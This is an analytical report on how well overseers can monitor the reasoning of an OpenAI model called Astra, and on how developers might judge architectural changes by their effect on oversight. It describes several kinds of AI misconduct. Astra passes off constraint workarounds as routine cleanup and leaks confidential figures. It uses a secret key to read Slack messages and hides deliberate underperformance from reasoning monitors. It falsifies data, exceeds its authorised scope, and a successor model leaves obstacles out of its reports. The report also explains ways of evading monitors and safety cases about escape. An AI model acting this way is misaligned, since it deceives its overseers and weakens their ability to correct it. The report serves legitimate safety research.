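The guess comes from the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. The claim that OpenAI limited the looping nearly confirms that Astra loops, but the public knows of it through a journalist's summary. Some coverage overstated what looping does. A looped model still writes a token after each set of repetitions, and Astra writes chains of thought, but Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer.

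Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* had stated as fact that an architectural change lets OpenAI's models think for longer before each token. The article also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been raising concerns about monitorability, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and had not been dismissed for raising safety concerns, which the researchers dispute.

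OpenAI's November study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra is the most informative later disclosure. According to Inc. Russia, the study links the loss of transparency not only to growing capability but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. The article does not include the number of layers or repetitions in Astra.

### Shorter reasoning and weaker evidence

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model, which answered questions about what Astra had done. It had access to only Astra's reasoning in some tests, only the actions and answers in others, and all three in the rest.

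The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had access to only the reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer. It also generally did worse on Astra when it had access to everything, but it did better on Astra when it had access to only actions and answers.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol at the same effort setting, with more of them empty or nearly empty. On three tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote at similar, longer lengths. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. On these, the added information changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as routine code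 cleanup, while Sol was more open about getting around the constraint.

Astra's better scores for monitoring actions are partly misleading. In one test, Sol and Astra leaked the same confidential figures. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored as easier to monitor because it was worse at hiding the leak. On the health questions, however, its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often, which is a real gain for a monitor that can't see the reasoning.

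### Control over the written reasoning

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had called models' poor control over their reasoning reassuring, but Astra's results weakened that reassurance. OpenAI reports that when the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about it 60.9% of the time, while Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The increase appeared on all three sets of exam-style questions and for all eight types of instruction. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

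When told to think about anything except the question, Astra used its written reasoning to describe sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. This requires both control over the text and the ability to find the answer without working it out in writing. A model that doesn't need its written reasoning can fill it with anything, which may be why OpenAI found that controllability rose together with the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability).

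OpenAI also tested whether Astra could use this control against a monitor. In one test, researchers told it to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

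Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor less when the misconduct is deliberate underperformance, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. When told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Sol and Astra both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. Researchers then told them to avoid detection as well. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which saw both the reasoning and the answers, caught almost none from either model, so part of this weakness predates Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance.

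Astra did much worse at hiding long reasoning. Researchers asked it to do a coding job while secretly solving a maths problem that takes it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It solved some of these problems, but a monitor checking for irrelevant maths always detected it. The chance of detection, d, therefore varies greatly with the kind of misconduct, from high for long calculations and conspicuous attacks to low for quiet failures that need little thought.

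### Conduct scores that depend on reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Its main evidence from realistic work is a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Researchers took real conversations between employees and earlier models, removed the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another model imitated the software tools' responses.

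A monitor then rated each turn for misconduct. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at that level or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

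OpenAI says it judged misconduct here from the models' chains of thought. A model that writes less could therefore receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The table combines OpenAI's flag counts with invented detection rates. The table assumes that the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misconduct and never raised a false alarm.

| Model | Assumed share caught | Flags | Actual cases | Cases missed |
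|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 90% | 73 | 81 | 8 |
| Astra | 90% | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| Astra | 81% | 34 | 42 | 8 |
| Astra | 60% | 34 | 57 | 23 |
| Astra | 42% | 34 | 81 | 47 |

If the monitor caught 60% of Astra's misconduct, Astra would still behave better than Sol, but overseers would miss nearly three times as many cases as they do with Sol. If it caught 42%, the two models would behave equally badly, and none of the apparent improvement would be real. A drop that large is unlikely for highly destructive actions, because OpenAI finds many of them incriminating enough to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. It is more plausible for subtler misconduct, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished.

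Some of OpenAI's other tests counted what the models did, so they depend less on readable reasoning. When Astra met a barrier such as a denied login, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In a version of the decoy test where nobody told the models to attack, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also caused fewer unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces (3.4%, compared with 18.8% for Sol) when neither model had a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. It would be hard to explain all of these large differences by poorer monitoring.

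Astra's results could still mislead if it behaved well because it recognised the tests. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned it. But this excludes only tasks on which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misconduct weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated and Apollo had only three days to test it.

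Financial Express reported that Astra went beyond its authorised scope more often than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, though it did so much less often when the instructions spelled out the limits.

The evidence suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol in many ordinary settings but gives overseers less to read, so its better behavior is less certain than it would be if Astra were as readable as Sol.

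### Why looping can't take all the blame

Pachocki replied on X that monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. He gives three such reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

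OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. But it was still investigating the cause when it released Astra, and the system card describes no experiment that isolates the architecture. Controllability is also only part of the problem. The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which would make a model less dependent on text even if its control over that text stayed the same. OpenAI's view is therefore compatible with the study's finding, and looping remains a possible contributor to the problem.

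The monitorability scores don't isolate the effect of looping. Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning, and looping, better pretraining or a reward for brevity could each have shortened it. OpenAI also changed its alignment training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. That training presumably improved Astra's conduct and might also have changed how Astra describes its plans. Isolating the effect of looping would require a comparison with an equally capable version of Astra built without it.

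Because length explains so much of the gap, longer chains of thought might partly close it. At the launch, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might get its models to write more in their chains of thought, extend its monitoring of them or add monitoring of activations, as Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Longer reasoning would cost more, and it wouldn't help with the two tests on which the gap remained at equal lengths.

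### The argument from precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed didn't necessarily think looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Hashim describes a stricter version of this view, that no company should take any step that trades monitorability for performance, because the norm matters more than the size of the step.

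Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, thinks the alarm was mostly hype, since looping only reuses layers. On that view, a rule that banned only looping would make little sense, because it would forbid a looped model but allow an ordinary model of equal depth. The critics can reply that adding repetitions to a finished model is easier than adding layers.

How much that matters depends on whether more repetitions would be useful. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt as writing that he would be a lot less concerned if Astra used only a few repetitions and its architecture didn't perform well with more. The evidence from small open models is mixed. Ouro gained little from more than four repetitions, while Huginn kept improving up to 32 on some tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent results for Astra, so outsiders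 can't tell whether it chose the present limit out of caution or merely because more repetitions wouldn't help.

Pachocki's prediction doesn't refute the argument from precedent. If monitoring will weaken anyway as models improve, avoiding looping won't preserve it, but each additional loss of monitorability leaves less time to develop a replacement. A strict norm against looping also wouldn't address improvements in pretraining, which may weaken monitoring more than looping does.

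OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not let monitoring decline further beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that good conduct carries over to new situations. In November, thezvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had found the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. The new version scored about the same as Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

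## Testing, forecasting and deciding on algorithmic changes

A developer who judged GPT-6.2 Astra only by its alignment scores would have seen little change from Astra, although the new version was better at evading some monitors. Whether an advance seems to matter for safety therefore depends on what the developer tests. There are at least four options:

- The values test checks whether the change is value-neutral, by comparing the changed model with an equally capable one built without it.
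- The matched-capability test compares the same two models, but checks whether overseers catch less misconduct in the changed one.
- The absolute test compares the new model with the one it replaces and counts any loss of oversight, even if greater capability caused it.
- The total-risk test compares the expected harm from uncaught misconduct before the change with the expected harm once developers have adapted their safeguards.

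Expected harm here is p(1 − d), the chance of uncaught misconduct, multiplied by s, the amount of harm it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better pretraining leaves p at 0.04, doubles s from 1 to 2, and lowers d from 0.90 to 0.80. Another developer reaches the same capability with the old training recipe and much more computing power, and its model has the same p and d. The change therefore passes the values test and the matched-capability test, but it fails the absolute test because d fell. Expected harm, p × (1 − d) × s, rises from 0.04 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.004 to 0.04 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.016. If new monitors and tighter permissions then raise d to 0.95, expected harm returns to 0.004 and the change passes the total-risk test.

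The table applies the tests to three real changes. Many entries are judgements, because nobody has built the matched models that would settle them.

| Change | Does it alter values? | Does it weaken oversight at matched capability? | Does it weaken oversight in absolute terms? | Does it raise total risk after safeguards adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained chain of thought | Sometimes, because rewarding results can teach a model to exploit flawed rewards | Probably the reverse, because an equally capable model that wrote less would be harder to read | No, it gave overseers reasoning to read | Unclear, because capability rose too |
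| Looped layers | Little evidence, though the Ouro models gave fewer harmful responses with more repetitions | Slightly, when researchers raised Ouro's repetitions from four to eight | Probably little with a few repetitions, possibly a lot with many | Depends on whether other monitors work on looped models |
| Better pretraining | No evidence that it does by itself | Depends on the comparison model | Yes, because models can do more without writing | Yes, unless other safeguards improve |

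The results of the values test and the oversight tests differ most for trained chain of thought. This training has the clearest record of teaching models bad habits, but it also gave overseers their best view of those habits. A developer who used only the values test would have worried more about it than about a looped model with hundreds of repetitions.

When a model with better pretraining is compared with an equally capable model, the result depends on how the comparison model reached that capability. If it writes longer chains of thought, better pretraining has weakened oversight. If it is larger instead, it may also do more in each forward pass, and the two models may be equally hard to monitor. The most useful comparison is with the design the developer would otherwise have used.

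The matched-capability test is the best guide for choosing between two designs. The absolute test is more relevant to whether existing safeguards are still good enough, because overseers have to monitor the model they have. The total-risk test fits the decision to release a model, but it needs estimates of p and s as well as d, so evidence about values still matters. It should count only safeguards that already work on the new model, because otherwise a developer could pass by promising a monitor that nobody has built.

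### Objections to judging a change by oversight

A more capable model can usually do more in each forward pass, so almost every advance would fail the absolute test, including a plain increase in computing power. The test therefore doesn't help a developer choose among them.

Developers can look for changes that weaken oversight more than their gain in capability would predict. Redwood Research suggests doing this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A developer would estimate how much a change raises the score both overall and without written reasoning, then compare the two increases with the historical pattern. According to Watts and Sokol, capability without written reasoning grew for years at about half the rate of capability with it. If that ratio held on the index, a change that added 10 points overall would normally add about 5 points without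 written reasoning, so a 12-point increase without it would be unusual.

Opaque serial depth also clearly distinguishes some changes from others. Sheffield and colleagues report that open models have not become much deeper in recent years, and they estimate that doubling depth by looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

These comparisons only partly answer the objection. Watts and Sokol think Astra broke the historical pattern, which leaves developers without a settled baseline. A change that fits the pattern can also be dangerous, because a given act of sabotage takes the same planning however good the model has become at other things. Comparing rates identifies unusual changes, but a developer still needs the absolute test to tell when ordinary changes have together become dangerous.

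Another objection is that written reasoning matters only because it helps overseers catch misconduct, so losing it does no harm if another method works equally well. The probes that Ferreira and colleagues trained on vector models give this objection some support. OpenAI was also using monitors of this general kind by August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The forum post *astra is hard to monitor* is therefore too sweeping in saying that OpenAI uses no other white-box techniques (methods that look inside the model).

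But OpenAI's investigators also examine whatever written reasoning is available, so the classifiers don't show that OpenAI could do without it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern running AI systems, rates activation monitoring as still at the research stage and finds no vendor that offers it.

Developers could test for a replacement for written reasoning by measuring uplift, which is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish this figure and suggests that a shrinking uplift would be a reason to reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving written reasoning. But uplift can also shrink because the reasoning has become less informative. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct with the reasoning and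 60% from actions alone, an uplift of 30 points. If better monitoring of actions raises the 60% to 85%, the uplift falls to 5 points and the reasoning has become nearly dispensable. If less informative reasoning lowers the 90% to 65%, the uplift also falls to 5 points, but overseers now miss 35% of misconduct instead of 10%.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan propose, in Davies and Bearman's summary, that a developer moving away from written reasoning should have to show that its model has not become harder to monitor. This would prevent the developer from relying on a replacement way of monitoring that doesn't exist yet. However, such a demonstration can cover only the kinds of misconduct testers thought to include, while people reading a chain of thought sometimes discover problems they weren't looking for.

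Before a model exists, it is also hard to measure how much a change would weaken oversight. By the time developers can test the finished model, they have already paid to train it and have a strong incentive to release it. Opaque serial depth helps because developers can calculate it before training begins. Redwood Research also wants outside scrutiny to cover promising prototypes, partly because abandoning an architecture costs a company less at that stage.

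Both methods have gaps. Better pretraining and rewards for brevity can make a model write less without changing its depth. Depth can also stay the same when agents that are already deeply recurrent switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, as Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge. A prototype would reveal some of these effects, but its results may not hold at full scale. Tests of earlier models gave little indication of how much control Astra would have over its chain of thought.

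### Forecasting capability and hidden capability

Forecasters often convert an algorithmic advance into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. If a new method gives the same performance for a third of the computation, it counts as tripling computing power. This is convenient for predicting models' capabilities, but it hides differences in how well humans can oversee those models. A better data recipe and a switch to reasoning in vectors instead of text would count the same in the forecast if each tripled efficiency, although overseers could read the model's reasoning only with the better data recipe.

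A forecast could instead track two quantities. Let W be the time horizon of a model that can write out its reasoning, and H the horizon of what it can do without overseers noticing. The no-CoT horizon is the most readily available proxy for H. A simple version of the forecast is

W(t) = W₀ × 2^(t/a)

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/b) × Jⁿ

where t is the time in years, a and b are the two doubling times, n is the number of sudden jumps so far, and J is the factor by which each jump multiplies H.

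This example assumes that W₀ = 10 hours and H₀ = 10 minutes, and that H doubles every year and W every six months, in line with the older trends. Each year also has a 20% chance of one jump that multiplies H by six. This is roughly the ratio between one estimate of Astra's horizon, 19 minutes, and GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes, though both figures are very uncertain. The forecast gives three possible outcomes after two years.

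| Jumps in two years | Chance | Horizon with writing | Hidden horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 160 hours | 40 minutes |
| One | 32% | 160 hours | 4 hours |
| Two | 4% | 160 hours | 24 hours |

Suppose the developer's safeguards are adequate only while H is below one hour. With smooth growth alone, H would take about 2.6 years to reach that limit. With jumps, there is a 36% chance it passes the limit within two years. The average forecast for H is 160 minutes, which matches none of the outcomes, so a developer should plan for the whole range. A forecast of W alone would be 160 hours in every case, so it would not show these differences in H.

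An architecture that raised H would probably raise W too, and jumps could go in either direction. A new monitor that could read vectors would reduce H without making the model less capable. The no-CoT proxy would miss this reduction. Tests in which a model tries to complete a secret task without being caught would measure H more directly. Forecasters would need to run these tests with a fixed monitor to see how the models were changing, and with the latest monitor to see how much still escaped notice.

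The chance of a jump is the hardest number to estimate. In 2025, Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* set up prediction markets on questions such as whether leading models will reason without tokens. Redwood Research asks companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff they devote to architectures that could allow more hidden reasoning. These disclosures would give forecasters earlier and better evidence. But a forecaster who watched only architecture might have missed Astra, whose depth OpenAI says is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

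### Rules for choosing a design

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers use monitorability scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. It gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. This resembles the matched-capability test. The advice is enough to decide easy cases like that one, but not harder ones, such as a large gain in capability for a moderate loss of legibility, because it doesn't specify how much legibility a given gain is worth. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, for example if future research shows that grading a model's reasoning is worth the loss of monitorability.

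Schulz identifies a risk in relying on such scores. If developers repeatedly choose training methods and architectures based on what monitors find, they will tend to keep the models whose faults the monitors miss. This selection could favour hidden misconduct even if nobody trains a model against a monitor. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of their design decisions and using them only as a final check.

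Taylor and colleagues (2026), among others, warn that some architectural changes could greatly reduce monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues cite this warning when they explain why depth is worth tracking. The warning helps developers decide which changes to examine, but it doesn't include a criterion for rejecting one.

Redwood Research's proposal of September 2026 would give outsiders the evidence to judge these decisions. It covers every general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would do three things:

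- They would report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across these models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. The evaluators wouldn't necessarily have to see the designs. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.
- They would share evidence on monitorability about every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings.
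- They would publish a policy that explained which architectures they considered risky, what evidence would reassure them and how they weighed performance against monitorability.

The experiments would include stress tests, in which a model works on an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then look for a more effective prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide its work. Fine-tuning guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test. Researchers would also examine cases of real misconduct for the largest steps of reasoning the model left out of its text.

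Redwood's rule is mainly about disclosure. A company could comply fully and still release a model that was much harder to monitor, if its policy allowed this.

### Safety cases

A safety case makes the decision on an algorithmic change depend on an argument that others can examine. The practice comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument applies only to deployment in a given context.

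Schulz proposes a two-part safety case for dangers such as a model copying itself out of the developer's control. The developer argues first that the model can't do this without writing out its reasoning, and second that a monitor would catch any reasoning that could make the escape possible. The rest of the model's reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because the argument only requires that the model can't work out an escape without revealing it. Any route to catastrophe that takes no readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

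To support the claim about silent ability, testers must prevent the model from using its answer as a scratchpad. But they must also let it show everything it can do silently, including what it can do with meaningless filler text. Schulz thinks that to support the claim about detection, testers should give the model every kind of help a prompt can provide, such as an explanation of the monitor and strategies for evading it. A widely used model will probably come across such advice anyway, perhaps in published research on monitoring.

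The argument is weakest on training. Schulz cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. A developer would therefore have to show that its own training had put much less pressure on the model to evade monitoring than those experiments did, and nobody has a rigorous way to make that comparison. During testing, a model might also hide its ability to evade the monitor.

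Astra makes both parts of such a case harder to defend, since it can do more without writing out its reasoning and can hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor that reads that reasoning. Schulz's approach uses the absolute test, because what the model can do without written reasoning has to stay below the level needed to cause a catastrophe. The argument is the same whether a new architecture, better pretraining or more computing power raised that ability.

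OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training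 pauses automatically. OpenAI also requires records that agents can't alter, which might have prevented the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

These guidelines come closest to the total-risk test because they cover the model together with its safeguards. They depend on the judgement of people who work for the developer, though OpenAI says its internal oversight bodies should also have access to the documents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would greatly improve on existing practice.

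### What developers had adopted by December 2026

By 18 November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had adopted at least part of its own proposal. The company says there that it has introduced safety cases, that it now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, and that its new requirements slow down releases. Its publication in April of the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues described was a step towards the standard evaluations that the Frontier Model Forum had recommended.

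Davies and Bearman checked how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October about five things: outside access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture, the legibility of the reasoning, its faithfulness, the monitor's detection rate, and the uplift from reading the reasoning. All three fully disclosed the uplift and partly disclosed the other four. A partial disclosure might cover only one kind of task or give summaries instead of raw reasoning. The companies also used different definitions and private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results or repeat them.

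Google DeepMind disclosed that its new Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and it had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the reasoning was the same length. Some companies also gave outsiders limited access. Developers in a pilot risk assessment by METR shared raw chains of thought from their internal models. Anthropic said it would generally try to give evaluators architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

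OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought, and Redwood Research's review of this shows that outside experts can check this kind of evidence. OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth falls well short of the depth reports Redwood wants, because it gives a broad range for one model and came from the company's chief scientist instead of an independent evaluator.

It is less clear that monitorability scores have changed any major decision. OpenAI released Astra despite a substantial fall in monitorability, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational damage may not be a strong enough deterrent. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but for poor conduct rather than poor monitorability. The company's head of safety systems cited the model's deception and tendency to exceed its authority, as thezvi quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

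That could change if companies agree on a limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only by showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wanted the first check to concern monitorability, but did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027.

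### Competition, secrecy and cost

Competition is the strongest practical reason for a developer not to act alone. A developer that gives up a more efficient architecture bears the whole disadvantage, while its rivals can use it to build a cheaper or more capable model. OpenAI uses this argument to support shared thresholds. Davies and Bearman think that regular disclosure would also help, because each company could see whether the others were preserving monitorability. But a company that saw its rivals giving up monitorability might do the same, so disclosure works best alongside an agreement about what happens in that case.

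Trade secrecy limits what companies will disclose. Architectural details can help competitors, and so can raw chains of thought, which other developers could use to train their own models. Reasoning may also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Redwood suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal less about the architecture. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified evaluators, governments and researchers.

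Even so, the most useful information may be the hardest to obtain. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures on five criteria, for a maximum of 25 points each. Outside access to chains of thought scored 22. Information about training pressure on the chain of thought scored only 12 because it is commercially sensitive and outsiders can't verify it, although they call this pressure the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. The scores are largely the researchers' own judgements, but they illustrate that companies can more easily disclose that a model has become hard to monitor than explain which training decision caused it.

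Monitoring also costs money. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds about 20% to the computing used for the activity it monitors, and that stricter security has significantly delayed its research. Changing a model to make it safer can have less predictable effects. Shah told interviewer Robert Wiblin that a single set of weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, so a change intended to improve one often affects others unexpectedly. A developer that kept a more readable architecture might therefore end up with a model that is slower, less reliable or worse in some way it hadn't thought to measure.
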